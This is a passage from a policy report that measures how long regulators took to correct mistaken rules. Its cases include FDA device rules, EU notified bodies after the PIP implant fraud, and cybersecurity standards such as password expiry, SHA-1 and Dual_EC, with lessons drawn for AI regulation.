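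The calculation is biased toward private auditors in one respect, because it assumes that they correct lax tests as promptly as strict ones. It also assumes that legislators will not fill in the details themselves, though Hadfield and Clark expect them to face pressure to do so after a serious accident.

New York City's law delegates the audit to private firms but specifies how often it takes place. An auditor who has read Facchini can advise a client to test again whenever the model changes, but the client does not have to agree. Until the city changes its rule, an employer who wants only to comply will buy one audit a year.

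## Medical devices: how long each kind of rule takes to rewrite

A company that makes heart monitors works under all four regimes. In the US it deals with statutes, binding FDA rules, FDA guidance and ISO standards, and before it can sell in Europe it usually needs a certificate from a notified body. Comparing the regimes within one industry removes some of the differences between industries that make other comparisons hard to trust. Records with dates also go back fifty years, to the 1976 law that first gave the FDA broad power over devices.

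### Binding rules

For a 2014 study in the journal *Health Affairs*, Thomas Hwang, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues used the regulatory agenda, the government's list of rules in preparation, to time the FDA's binding rules on drugs, devices, vaccines and blood products that took effect between 2000 and 2012. Forty of these, about a tenth, counted as significant. The median time to finish a significant rule was 7.3 years, according to Medical Xpress' *Quantifying the FDA's rulemaking delays highlights the need for transparency* (2014). Most of that time was spent before the proposal and on deliberation after review, which supports Pierce's side of the ossification debate. Legal Planet gives about 2.5 years for an average agency's economically significant rule, though the two figures may not count the early stages the same way.

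The rules that spent longest under review at the White House office OIRA also tended to come out less strict than the FDA had proposed, Carollo reports in *FDA rulemaking process lacks transparency, efficiency*. In one case the FDA postponed the dates for taking inhalers with environmentally harmful propellants off the market. The delay may not have caused the weakening, since a contested rule is likely to take longer and to attract more pressure.

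Much of that pressure came from companies. Hwang and colleagues could get most of the public comments electronically for only four of the 40 rules. About half of those comments came from industry, and requests for less strict requirements were 12 times as likely to come from industry as from anyone else. Four rules are too few to prove much. But if the pattern holds, slow rulemaking is worse at tightening lax rules than its median time suggests, because the new rule may be weaker than the one the agency first thought necessary.

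As work on the rules went on, the FDA's estimates of their benefits fell by 15% and its estimates of their costs rose by 25%. Carollo also reports that the rules with a cost-benefit analysis, half of the 40, took longest. The analysis may have justified some of the delay if the later estimates were more accurate, but the study cannot show whether they were.

The FDA can move much faster. On 3 October 2023 it proposed to regulate tests that laboratories develop for their own use, and it published the final rule seven months later, on 6 May 2024. *Laboratory-developed tests and in vitro diagnostics*, an overview for pathologists, says many people thought the agency was hurrying so that a new Congress, which can cancel recent rules by a simple majority, could not cancel this one. The agency refused a request from 89 organisations for more time to comment. A federal court in Texas struck the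 rule down in March 2025 because it held that the FDA had no authority over such tests, a problem that more time for comments would not have fixed.

Brennan (2016), in *FDA Kicks Pharma, Device Rule Finalizations Down the Road, Past Obama's Presidency*, found FDA rules that had been on the agenda for decades. The median of 7.3 years excludes them because Hwang and colleagues timed only rules that the agency finished.

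### Guidance

The FDA's guidance appears to take less time than rules. In 2015 the agency told a Senate committee that its Center for Devices and Radiological Health had taken an average of 797 days, or 2.2 years, to turn a draft into final guidance, and that its centres for drugs and biological products had been slightly faster (BioCentury's *FDA reports delays in finalizing draft guidances* (2015)). The figures cover guidance finished between June 2009 and June 2014. They start at the draft, so they leave out the early work that accounts for much of the 7.3 years for rules.

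The averages also leave out drafts that the FDA never finished, of which it listed 171 from before 2014. The agency said that the experts who write guidance also review products under legal deadlines, and that in fast-moving fields it may wait "until our recommendations can stabilize". Waiting makes sense when a field is about to settle, but with AI it could postpone the final text indefinitely.

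Health Law Advisor (2024), a law firm's blog, later measured how long the FDA took to turn draft guidance into final guidance, using documents finalized since 2011 and still in effect. The average wait rose over a dozen years from under 20 months to more than 60. One unfinished draft was over 30 years old. The device centre was among the fastest parts of the agency, with a delay of about a year and a half.

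The writer is an industry lawyer whose 1995 petition led the FDA to adopt its rules on writing guidance, an interest he discloses. A bigger problem is that he averaged by year of completion, as Public Citizen did for binding rules, so a year in which staff finish many old drafts looks slow. The rise is large enough that some of it is probably real.

The device centre does better partly because device makers pay fees towards the FDA's reviews, and the agency promises certain results in return. According to FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidance Development*, these promises include acting on 80% of drafts within three years of the end of the comment period and all of them within five, as resources permit. The centre has mostly met the three-year target. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* shows that it acted within three years on 106 of the 118 drafts (90%) it issued in fiscal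 years 2016 to 2022. It acted within five years on 97 of the 103 drafts from 2016 to 2021.

"Acted on" is a generous measure, because the centre can meet the target by withdrawing a draft, reopening the comment period or publishing a new draft. Only a final text or a withdrawal ends the uncertainty. But even a loose deadline is unusual. The rest of the agency has no equivalent incentive, and a body that wrote AI guidance would probably need one.

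The centre also looks for errors in old guidance. In fiscal 2025 it received comments on documents from 1985, 1995, 2005 and 2015, withdrew two that no longer reflected its thinking and began considering revisions to several others. This is an easy way to find mistakes that nobody has complained about, but a ten-year interval would be far too long for AI.

Pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate how much oxygen a patient's blood carries, show how long a mistake can last. In 2013 the FDA recommended that makers test them on at least ten people, at least two of them with dark skin. In December 2020 researchers at the University of Michigan published a comparison of the clips' readings with laboratory blood tests. Among patients whose clip gave a reassuring reading of 92% to 96%, 11.7% of Black patients had dangerously low oxygen, compared with 3.6% of white patients. Smaller laboratory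 studies had reported the bias as early as 2005.

The FDA warned the public within about two months of the Michigan study, but it did not publish a draft recommending tests on 150 or more people across a range of skin tones until January 2025. In October 2026 it put the final version on its second-tier list for the coming year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Companies could test more people than the 2013 text recommended, but a maker whose clip passed the recommended test had little reason to pay for a harder one.

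The device centre may now be trying to issue guidance faster. Stowe (2026), in *Regulatory must reads*, reports that early in 2026 it began to use more Level 2 guidance, which takes effect without prior comment. He warns that uncertainty often follows when an agency skips the comment process. He works for a company that advises device makers, which value predictability. But comments also catch errors, so guidance issued without prior comment may need correcting sooner.

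### Metal-on-metal hips

The 1976 device law divides devices into three classes by risk. Devices in the highest-risk class normally need premarket approval, which requires evidence, usually from clinical trials, that they are safe and effective. Congress made an exception for types of device already on sale. Until the FDA asked for that evidence, companies could sell new versions after showing that they were "substantially equivalent" to an older product. This route, called 510(k) clearance, seldom requires a clinical trial.

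Metal-on-metal hips, in which a metal ball turns in a metal socket, fell under the exception. The FDA put them in the top class in 1987 but did not ask for the evidence. In 1990 Congress told the agency to review all such devices and decide by December 1995 which should stay in the top class. In January 2009 GAO reported that the FDA had still not finished and had cleared 228 submissions for top-class devices by the easier route over five years.

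The FDA cleared the ASR hip, made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, in this way in 2005. Australia's national joint replacement registry began reporting in 2007 that patients with ASR hips needed unusually many repeat operations. DePuy recalled the ASR in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. British registry data suggested that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

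In May 2011 the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hips to study their patients. Congress gave it a quicker tool in July 2012. Until then the agency had needed a full rulemaking to move a device type to another class or to demand evidence for it. Under the new law it could do either by order, in four steps:

1. It publishes a proposed order.
2. A panel of outside experts meets to discuss the device.
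3. The public comments.
4. The agency publishes the final order, without the economic analysis and White House review that a significant rule needs.

The FDA proposed an order for the hips in January 2013 and finished it three years and a month later, in February 2016. The order gave companies 90 days to apply for approval or stop selling. The agency had begun gathering information on the remaining old device types in April 2009, almost seven years before the final order. That is close to the median for a full rule. The change of procedure did not make this case fast, since Congress had removed only some of the steps. FDA staff still had to collect the evidence, hold the panel and deal with companies' objections, and Congress had set no deadline that forced them to hurry.

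By 2016 the FDA's order mattered less to patients than its date suggests, because most American surgeons had already stopped using the implants after reading the registry reports. They could do this because Australia counted every repeat operation and published the results by product. Nobody publishes comparable failure rates for AI systems, so AI users may not be able to do the same.

### The quality rule

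The FDA's quality rule governs how medical device makers run their design and production. In 1996 the agency adopted a version that corrected its 1978 rule, which covered manufacturing but included little on design. A factory could follow the 1978 rule perfectly and still produce devices with faulty designs. In January 1990, the FDA published a study of the previous six years' recalls, which traced about 44% of the quality problems behind them to design.

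The FDA accepted this quickly because the evidence was its own. It announced plans to revise the rule in June 1990, and later that year Congress gave it explicit authority over design. It published a proposal in November 1993 and the final rule in October 1996. The rule took effect in June 1997, but the agency did not enforce the design requirements for another year. The correction lag was therefore about eight and a half years, even though the FDA had found the mistake itself and Congress supported the change.

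The 1996 rule then stayed almost unchanged for nearly thirty years. ISO published the first edition of ISO 13485, its quality standard for device makers, a few weeks after the FDA finished its rule, and published new editions in 2003 and 2016. Regulators in much of the world came to rely on the ISO standard, so a company that sold both in the US and abroad had to show that it met two largely overlapping sets of requirements. Under the 2016 edition, companies also had to consider risk throughout their work, whereas the FDA's rule mentioned risk analysis only once.

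In 2018 the FDA announced a plan to adopt the ISO standard. It published the proposal in February 2022 and the final rule in February 2024, and it estimated that companies would save more than $500 million a year. The rule took effect on 2 February 2026. It incorporates the 2016 edition by reference, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), so the dated-reference problem means the FDA will need another rulemaking to adopt the next edition. The day after the rule took effect, the FDA issued new versions of two guidance documents, on production software and cybersecurity (FDA, *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals*, 2026). Guidance that explains a binding rule can therefore change almost as soon as the rule does, as long as staff have had two years' notice.

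The FDA has a quicker process for narrower technical standards, such as a method for testing batteries. It keeps a list of standards it recognises, and a company can cite one to show that its device meets part of the requirements, or show this in another way. The FDA can add a new edition without a rulemaking, and since 2016 the law has required it to answer a request to recognise a standard within 60 days. If the FDA had put ISO 13485 on such a list instead of into a binding rule, it could adopt the next edition in months, but inspectors would have less power over companies that preferred not to follow it.

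### Change plans for AI devices

A company normally needs a new submission to the FDA before it makes a software change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits a pacemaker better than an AI program that improves as its maker retrains it on more data. The FDA's draft commitments to industry, *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, set an average target of 128 days for deciding on a 510(k) submission, falling to 112 by the end of that period. At that pace, a company that retrained its program every three months would have the next version ready before it had permission to release the last one.

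A "predetermined change control plan" lets the FDA approve a series of changes to a device before the company makes them. A company could use one, for example, for a program that flags possible strokes on brain scans.

1. The company lists the changes it expects to make and how often, such as retraining the program to read scans from a new brand of scanner.
2. For each change it writes a protocol. This sets out the data it will collect, how it will decide which scans really show a stroke, and the score that the new version must reach. It also says how the company will inform hospitals and how it could return to the old version.
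3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect.
4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device and authorises both.
5. When the company later makes a listed change, it tests the new version under the protocol. If the program passes, the company can release it without a new submission. If it fails and the company cannot resolve the failure, the old version stays.

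A change that is not in the plan goes through the normal process. Hospitals can learn about the plan because the FDA recommends that the label mention it and that public summaries describe the planned changes and tests.

The FDA described predetermined change control plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress wrote them into law in December 2022, which settled any doubt about whether the agency could authorise changes in advance. The FDA published draft guidance on 3 April 2023 and the final version on 4 December 2024 (FDA, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, 2024). The agency reissued it on 18 August 2025, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The draft took 20 months to become final, close to the device centre's usual speed. The final guidance came five years and eight months after the discussion paper.

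King & Spalding thought the draft and the final 2024 guidance were largely consistent. The FDA widened its terms from machine learning to AI, asked for more detail on monitoring, and dropped a firm ban on plans that change what a device is for. It had reviewed some plans before it finished the guidance, so companies did not have to wait for it.

The plan makes it faster to correct products, not rules. But the score in the protocol is in practice a small rule that the FDA has set for one device, and it can be wrong. Suppose the stroke program has to find 90% of strokes and researchers later show that the test scans were too easy. The company can keep releasing new versions that pass, but it needs a new submission to revise the plan itself. King & Spalding also report that the FDA will not review the authorised plan again when a company submits some other change. This saves work but removes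 an opportunity to notice that a test has become too easy. An expiry date on the test data would be a sensible addition.

The plans also do not suit a program that keeps learning while hospitals use it. The law firm King & Spalding points out that the manufacturer must still validate the entire device after each change, which is very hard for a program that changes every day. The difficulty is real, though the firm's clients include device makers that would like this requirement relaxed.

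Other regulators are following. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, to which the FDA belongs, finalised principles for change plans in August 2026 (RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*). The FDA said it wanted to publish a final text on change plans for all devices in fiscal 2026.

The FDA has moved more slowly on its guidance for managing AI devices over their whole life. It published a draft in January 2025, and Taylor reports that the final text is a priority for the year to September 2027. The FDA also wants to publish draft guidance on generative AI in that year, following its first discussion paper on the subject on 18 August 2026 (FDA (2026)). If that draft comes out in September 2027 and the FDA takes as long to finalize it as it took with its guidance on change plans, the final version will arrive in about May 2029, six and a half years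 after ChatGPT's release.

### The PIP breast implants and Europe's notified bodies

In Europe, notified bodies approve most devices, not a government agency. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing firm, certified the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) in 1997. For years PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical silicone described in its file. Surgeons reported that the implants ruptured unusually often, and in March 2010 inspectors from the French medicines agency visited the factory and found the wrong silicone. The agency stopped sales within weeks. By then several hundred thousand women had the implants.

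TÜV Rheinland had inspected PIP eight times, but it announced every visit in advance, so PIP could hide the evidence. The auditors checked the company's quality system but did not test implants or look at its business records. The purchase records alone would have raised suspicion, because PIP was buying far too little medical silicone for the number of implants it sold.

TÜV Rheinland's auditors had probably kept to the letter of the law. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that, under the rules then in force, notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records unless they had evidence that something was wrong. French courts later held TÜV Rheinland negligent anyway. PIP committed the fraud, but the rule for auditors was too lax and also had them focus on the wrong thing, paperwork that the company controlled.

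An FDA inspector had found problems at PIP much earlier, in May 2000, and the agency then sent a public warning letter that listed 11 departures from its quality rule. The letter concerned saline implants, so it did not expose the silicone fraud, which seems to have started later. It could still have prompted European auditors to look harder, but they went on announcing their visits in advance.

The EU first corrected the mistake in February 2012, when the European Commission agreed a plan of immediate action with the member states. In September 2013 the Commission published a non-binding recommendation that notified bodies visit each company unannounced at least once every three years. It also asked them to compare the raw materials a company bought with the products it made, which would probably have caught PIP. Surprise audits became common because the national authorities that supervise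 notified bodies took the recommendation seriously.

The binding version took much longer. The Commission had been consulting on new device rules since 2008, before the scandal, and proposed a regulation in September 2012. The European Parliament and the member states adopted it in April 2017. The regulation requires a surprise visit only once every five years, which is looser than the earlier recommendation.

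The new regulation was meant to apply from May 2020, but the EU postponed it to May 2021 because of the pandemic. Devices with old certificates had until May 2024 to get new ones. In March 2023 the EU extended that deadline to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others.

Certifiers had become the bottleneck. Authorities had to approve every notified body again under stricter criteria, and fewer bodies qualified. By October 2022, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications for new certificates and issued 1,990, while more than 20,000 old certificates awaited replacement. Hospitals feared that useful devices would disappear because nobody had time to certify them. Private certification adds capacity that governments lack, but stricter supervision of certifiers can reduce that capacity just when companies need it most. An AI law that relied on a handful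 of qualified auditors would face the same shortage almost immediately.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed another revision to reduce the burden. Among other changes, notified bodies would review certificates periodically, and certificates would no longer expire after a maximum of five years. Parliament and the member states have to agree on the text. The Commission has good evidence that the present system is slow and expensive, but certifiers must apply the latest criteria when they renew a certificate. Without renewal, they would have to apply those criteria during the periodic reviews. The EU would be loosening parts of its response to PIP before all the devices it covers have had to comply.

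### Seven corrections on one clock

The table gives the three parts of the correction lag, in years, for the cases above. The starting dates are debatable. For the hips, detection starts with the Australian registry's report in 2007, although Congress had told the FDA to review such devices in 1990. For the oximeters, it starts in December 2020, and starting in 2005 would add 15 years. For the PIP cases, it starts with the inspection in March 2010. Detection ends with the FDA's proposed order for the hips and with the Commission's 2012 action plan for PIP.

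Revision took more than five years in five of the seven cases. The exceptions are the FDA's order on hips and the Commission's recommendation, neither of which had to go through a full rulemaking or a legislature. Guidance doesn't look faster than binding rules in these cases when the work before the draft is counted, but these are troubled cases, and the device centre finishes most of its drafts sooner. Uptake is the hardest stage to put a date on, because companies rarely announce when they started to follow a new text.

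| Mistaken rule | Instrument of correction | Detection | Revision | Uptake | Correction lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US quality rule ignored design | Binding rule, 1996 | 0.4 | 6.3 | 1.7 | 8.4 |
| US quality rule out of step with ISO 13485 | Binding rule, 2024 | Unknown | 5.7 | 2.0 | Unknown; at least 7.7 |
| Metal hips sold without premarket approval | FDA order, 2016 | About 5 | 3.1 | 0.2 on paper; most surgeons had already stopped | About 8.5 |
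| Oximeters tested on too few people with dark skin | FDA guidance, draft 2025 | 0.2 | Unfinished after 5.6 | Unknown | Unknown; over 5.8 |
| New submission needed for each major AI update | Statute, 2022, and FDA guidance, 2024 | Unknown | 3.7 to the statute, 5.7 to the guidance | Unknown | Unknown; at least 5.7 to the guidance |
| EU auditors announced their visits | Commission recommendation, 2013 | 1.9 | 1.6 | Unknown | Unknown; at least 3.5 |
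| EU auditors announced their visits | EU regulation, 2017 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 4.1 for new devices, up to 11.7 for old ones | 11.2 to 18.8 |

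## Cybersecurity: how long corrected standards take to reach practice

In most of the American device cases, the FDA both made the mistake and corrected it. In cybersecurity, several bodies often copy the same advice into their own documents, so one mistake can appear in a federal guideline, a payment-card contract and an auditor's checklist at the same time. Each body has to correct its own document, and a company subject to all three cannot drop the practice until the last one is corrected.

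### Passwords that expire

In 2004 NIST published a guideline on how people log in to government systems. Bill Burr, a NIST manager, wrote an appendix that rated passwords as stronger if users had to mix capital letters, digits and symbols. Companies adopted this advice along with the older practice of making users change passwords regularly, often every 90 days. Burr told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that he regretted much of what he had done. He had found little data on real passwords and had relied on a paper from the 1980s.

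Regular password changes are meant to lock out a thief who has stolen a password, but this works only if the thief cannot guess the next one. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) was the first large study of how hard that is. It used the password histories of more than 7,700 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, which had required users to choose a new password every three months. The researchers' programs guessed each new password by making small edits to the old one, such as changing "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2" or replacing a letter with a similar-looking symbol. The order of guesses matters because an attacker may get only a few. Zhang and colleagues proved that finding the best order is computationally intractable, so they used an approximation that starts with the edits that account for the most password changes.

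In an offline attack, where the attacker has a stolen file and can test unlimited guesses, the programs found the next password for 41% of accounts on average, taking under three seconds per account. In an online attack, where guesses must go through a login page, they broke 17% of accounts with fewer than five guesses on average. Among users who had already made small edits to earlier passwords, the offline success rate was 63%.

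These figures may be somewhat high, because the sample left out accounts whose old passwords were too strong to crack. The study also had no comparison group without expiry, so it could not show whether forced changes lead people to choose worse passwords, as earlier surveys had suggested. Expiry did defeat the offline programs on 59% of accounts. But a thief who has had a working password for weeks has usually had time to take what he wanted or create another way in, so the benefit is small for a rule that bothers every user several times a year.

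Some experts drew that conclusion quickly. A month after the study came out, Schneier wrote in *Changing Passwords* (2010) that choosing a good password matters far more than changing it, and added a reference to the study. NIST was slower, and kept Burr's appendix in the new editions of its guideline published in December 2011 and August 2013. In 2015, a British government agency advised organisations to stop forcing regular changes. NIST did so in June 2017, writing that organisations "should not" require regular changes or particular mixtures of characters.

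NIST took another eight years to change "should not" to "shall not" in its rule on password expiry. In NIST's usage, "should not" is a recommendation, while "shall not" is a prohibition for anyone who claims to follow the guideline. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) introduced the new wording on 31 July 2025, after drafts in December 2022 and August 2024. According to NIST (2025), the whole revision took almost four years and drew nearly 6,000 comments. Probably few of those comments defended password expiry, but the new wording had to wait for the rest of the revision, which also covered matters such as how to check a person's identity.

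Auditors lagged behind NIST, even when they worked from NIST's own documents. Federal auditors check agencies against a separate NIST catalogue of security controls, under which agencies still had to set a maximum lifetime for passwords until September 2020. For three years, an agency could therefore fail a check by following NIST's guideline. In February 2022, ISO's handbook of security controls, which many certifiers consult, dropped its advice to enforce regular password changes.

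The PCI Security Standards Council changed its rule on passwords at about the same time. Its standard, PCI DSS, binds shops and payment firms by contract, because banks require it of anyone who takes cards. It used to require them to change passwords every 90 days. Version 4.0, published in March 2022, applies that rule only where a password is the sole check at login, and companies can avoid it by continuously analysing the risk of each account. The old version stayed valid until March 2024, more than thirteen years after the study. PCI DSS still requires passwords to contain both letters and digits. NIST's guideline forbids imposing that requirement, so a company that uses passwords cannot comply with both.

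Nobody seems to have measured which of these changes had the most effect on practice. Microsoft's removal of password expiry from its recommended Windows security settings in May 2019 was probably important, because many administrators copy those settings. But no one can make a company give up the old rule, and some websites still ask users for a new password every month or two.

### SHA-1 and the browsers

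SHA-1 is a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a 160-bit fingerprint. Certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites, used it for years to sign web certificates. An authority signs only a certificate's fingerprint, so an attacker who can make two certificates with the same fingerprint can ask the authority to sign a harmless one and then move the signature to a forged one, such as a certificate for a bank's website.

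Finding two messages with the same 160-bit fingerprint by brute force takes about 2⁸⁰ attempts. In February 2005 the cryptographers Xiaoyun Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announced a method that needed about 2⁶⁹ attempts, roughly 2,000 times fewer. Nobody was known to have that much computing power then, but computing gets cheaper and attacks on hash functions usually improve.

NIST accepted the evidence against SHA-1 within about a year. In March 2006 it told federal agencies to stop using SHA-1 for digital signatures as soon as practical, and by the end of 2010 at the latest. In January 2011 it extended the deadline to the end of 2013. Vumetric's *NIST says you better dump weak SHA-1 ... by 2030* (2022) reports that NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for signatures, with limited exceptions, in 2013.

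The ban had little effect on the web at first. In January 2014, a few weeks after it took effect, NIST obtained a new SHA-1 certificate for its own website, as the internet monitoring firm Netcraft pointed out. About nine in ten web certificates still used SHA-1 at the time.

Certificate authorities had no strong reason to hurry. Their customers would complain if a new certificate did not work on old phones, while a forged certificate would mostly hurt other people. The CA/Browser Forum's first common rules for ordinary certificates, in force from 2012, allowed SHA-1 until most people's browsers could handle its successor. In *Intent to Deprecate* (2014), Chrome's developers proposed acting without waiting for the authorities, which did not see SHA-1 as a big enough risk.

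The developers had learned from MD5, an older hash function that researchers had more or less broken by 2004 and used to obtain a fraudulent certificate in 2008. So many sites used MD5 that Chrome could not drop it until December 2011, and when it did, some companies' security products stopped working. The developers concluded that authorities and software vendors would go on using SHA-1 for as long as browsers supported it.

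A certificate is useless to a website if browsers reject it, so browser makers can enforce a rule without a vote. Microsoft acted first, announcing in November 2013 that Windows would stop accepting SHA-1 certificates on 1 January 2017. In March 2014, Wilson (2014) sent the Forum a mild draft, *SHA1 Deprecation Ballot*, under which certificate authorities "should" begin to move away from SHA-1 and tell customers about Microsoft's date. In September 2014, Google announced that Chrome would soon show weaker security symbols for sites with long-lasting SHA-1 certificates.

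On 2 October 2014 Wilson, who worked for the certificate authority DigiCert, proposed a firmer text to the Forum that banned new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016. The vote closed two weeks later with 27 members in favour and one, the Japanese authority SECOM, against, according to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 118* (2014). The stated reason for the ballot was that several software makers had already announced that they would drop SHA-1. Markham (2014), writing in *Ballot 118* for Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said that a Forum requirement was "basically the same thing" as a requirement from the browsers, because every site has to work in recent browsers.

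The consortium took two weeks to make a binding change, but its members had done very little in the nine years before that. The vote mainly recorded what Microsoft and Google had already decided.

The browser makers also enforced the ban. WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, voted for it, then broke it by issuing SHA-1 certificates in 2016 that were backdated to December 2015. Mozilla investigated, and by the end of October 2016 Apple, Mozilla and Google had all announced that they would stop trusting new WoSign certificates. Few private certifiers face so severe a penalty, and it came within weeks, when a lawsuit might have taken years.

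Chrome stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates in January 2017. About four weeks later, researchers from Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first pair of different files with the same SHA-1 fingerprint. The web had replaced SHA-1 twelve years after the warning, just before anyone publicly broke it. That is a better result than the delay suggests, though a government with enough computing power may have been able to forge certificates earlier.

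Browser makers have no such power over machines that never open a web page. In early 2016 the payment company Worldpay still had thousands of card terminals that could not use anything newer than SHA-1, and Mozilla agreed to let it have a few new SHA-1 certificates after the ban. The Forum did not vote to end the last uses of SHA-1 until January 2026. Dickson (2026), in *Voting Period Begins*, opened the ballot on 16 January, and Zacharopoulos (2026), in *Initial Vote Results on Ballot SC097*, announced eight days later that it had passed with the support of all 26 certificate issuers that voted.

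NIST will be the last to finish phasing out SHA-1. NIST (2022) set 31 December 2030 as the end date for all applications, almost 26 years after the 2005 attack. Part of that delay is harmless because some uses of SHA-1, such as checking that a message came from someone who shares a secret key, are not affected by the weakness that Wang, Yin and Yu found.

AI has no exact equivalent of a browser. Cloud companies, app stores and large customers come closest, since they could refuse models that lack a current certificate. But most of the large cloud companies also develop AI models or invest in firms that do, so they would be enforcing rules against themselves and their partners. The browser makers were not neutral either, and there are only a few of them. Because nobody else can veto their decisions, they can correct mistakes across the web quickly, but they could also impose new ones.

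### A random-number generator nobody trusted

Encryption depends on secret keys that nobody can predict, so software needs a good source of random numbers. In 2006 NIST approved four random number generators, including Dual_EC_DRBG (Dual_EC). The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and advises on American ones, had promoted Dual_EC.

Dual_EC uses two fixed points on a curve, P and Q. At each step it has a secret number r, and it uses rQ to produce its output and rP to produce its next internal state. Anyone who knows a number e such that P = eQ can multiply the output by e, which gives erQ = rP, and so learn the next state and predict every later output. Dual_EC leaves out 16 bits of each output, but that gives an attacker only 65,536 possibilities to try. Whoever chose P and Q could easily have known e, and nobody else can work it out in practice.

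Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained this at a cryptography conference in August 2007. They did not accuse the NSA, and they had no proof that anyone knew e. NIST kept Dual_EC in the standard, including in the January 2012 edition. Keeping it was a mistake on the evidence available in 2007, whatever the NSA knew. The standard offered three other generators, all far faster, so users would have lost almost nothing if NIST had dropped Dual_EC.

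In September 2013 newspapers reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, suggested the agency had deliberately weakened the standard. Within days, NIST advised against using Dual_EC. RSA Security, which had made it the default in a code library used by many encryption products, gave its customers the same advice a few weeks later, according to Threatpost.

The formal correction took longer. NIST published a draft without Dual_EC on 21 April 2014, another on 21 November, and the final text in June 2015. The deletion took 21 months, though hardly anyone opposed it. Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014) complained that even the April draft came more than six months after the leak. But the delay probably did little harm, since NIST had already told everyone what to do in its warning. NIST also began reviewing how it develops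 cryptographic standards and published a draft of new procedures in February 2014.

ISO had included Dual_EC in its standard for random numbers, ISO/IEC 18031. It issued a corrigendum in 2014 and an amendment on generators of this type in 2017. One of them probably removed Dual_EC, though their titles don't show which. ISO therefore seems to have corrected the standard between a few months and about four years after the leak.

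The years of inaction may have harmed customers of Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment. Its firewalls used Dual_EC with a different Q, and in 2013 the company assured customers that this made the firewalls safe. In December 2015 it disclosed that someone had secretly altered its code. Researchers found that the intruders had replaced Juniper's Q with another in 2012, which would have let them read customers' encrypted traffic. In January 2016 Juniper promised to remove Dual_EC. If NIST had withdrawn Dual_EC in 2007, Juniper might have removed it before the intruders arrived.

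### Certificates that freeze the code

US federal agencies may buy encryption software and chips only if the products have passed validation under a standard called FIPS 140. NIST runs the validation programme with a Canadian agency, and private laboratories do the testing.

1. A vendor hires an accredited laboratory and gives it a particular version of its module, the part of a product that does the encryption.
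2. The laboratory tests the algorithms, checks the design and sends a report to the programme.
3. Officials review the report and issue a certificate for that version. Vendors have often waited more than a year for this step.
4. If the vendor changes the module, it has to go back to the laboratory. Minor changes get a shorter review, and there is a quicker route for repairing known vulnerabilities, but a substantial change needs new tests.

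Until the review ends, a customer has to choose between a certified module with a known flaw and a repaired one without a certificate, and an auditor who works from a checklist will accept the flawed one.

The OpenSSL project's free encryption code runs on a large share of web servers. In December 2013, a user found that the Dual_EC generator in its validated module crashed whenever anyone tried to use it. The developers decided not to repair it, because changing a validated module takes "considerable expense and effort", and began removing Dual_EC altogether. Fortunately, the bug meant that no customer could have been relying on the suspect generator, but failing to repair a different bug for the same reason would have left customers exposed.

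Deadlines lengthen the queue. After 2030 the US government will not be able to buy modules that still use SHA-1, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST to Scrap SHA-1 Algorithm by 2030*. Chris Celi, a NIST computer scientist, advised companies to submit new versions well in advance because submissions pile up before a deadline. Changing the standard itself takes even longer. NIST approved a new edition of FIPS 140 in March 2019 and allowed certificates under the 2001 edition to remain active until September 2026.

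A FIPS 140 certificate covers one exact version of a cryptographic module, so it stays accurate but discourages repairs. New York City's annual audit of hiring tools has the opposite fault, because it still counts after the tool has changed. In January 2025, FedRAMP, which approves cloud services for federal use, adopted a sensible compromise and began to let providers run patched versions of validated modules. Certifiers of AI agents could similarly let a developer release a safety fix at once and test it afterwards.

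### The binding rule for health data

The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) binds US hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle data for them. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it in 2003. It calls only for procedures for "creating, changing, and safeguarding" passwords. It never set a 90-day limit, so HHS had nothing to correct when NIST reversed its advice. The broad wording stayed correct for longer than any of the detailed password rules.

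Elsewhere the broad wording left the rule too lax. The rule does not mention multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and an organisation can leave data unencrypted if it documents why encryption would not be reasonable. In February 2024 criminals used stolen login details to enter a server without multi-factor authentication at Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments across the US. They took data on about 190 million people, and many pharmacies and clinics could not get paid for weeks.

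HHS had announced two months before the attack that it would update the rule. On 6 January 2025 it published a proposal that would require encryption and multi-factor authentication, with few exceptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports that the proposal drew nearly 5,000 comments and would be the first major update in more than ten years.

HHS estimated that the proposal would cost about $9 billion in the first year. In December 2025 more than 100 health care organisations asked the department to withdraw it. Troutman Pepper Locke's *HIPAA Rulemaking Delays* (2026) names the trade group CHIME as their leader. Small clinics may be right that they cannot afford everything in the proposal. But hardly anyone disputes that a second check at login works, and HHS could have required one in a separate, short rule.

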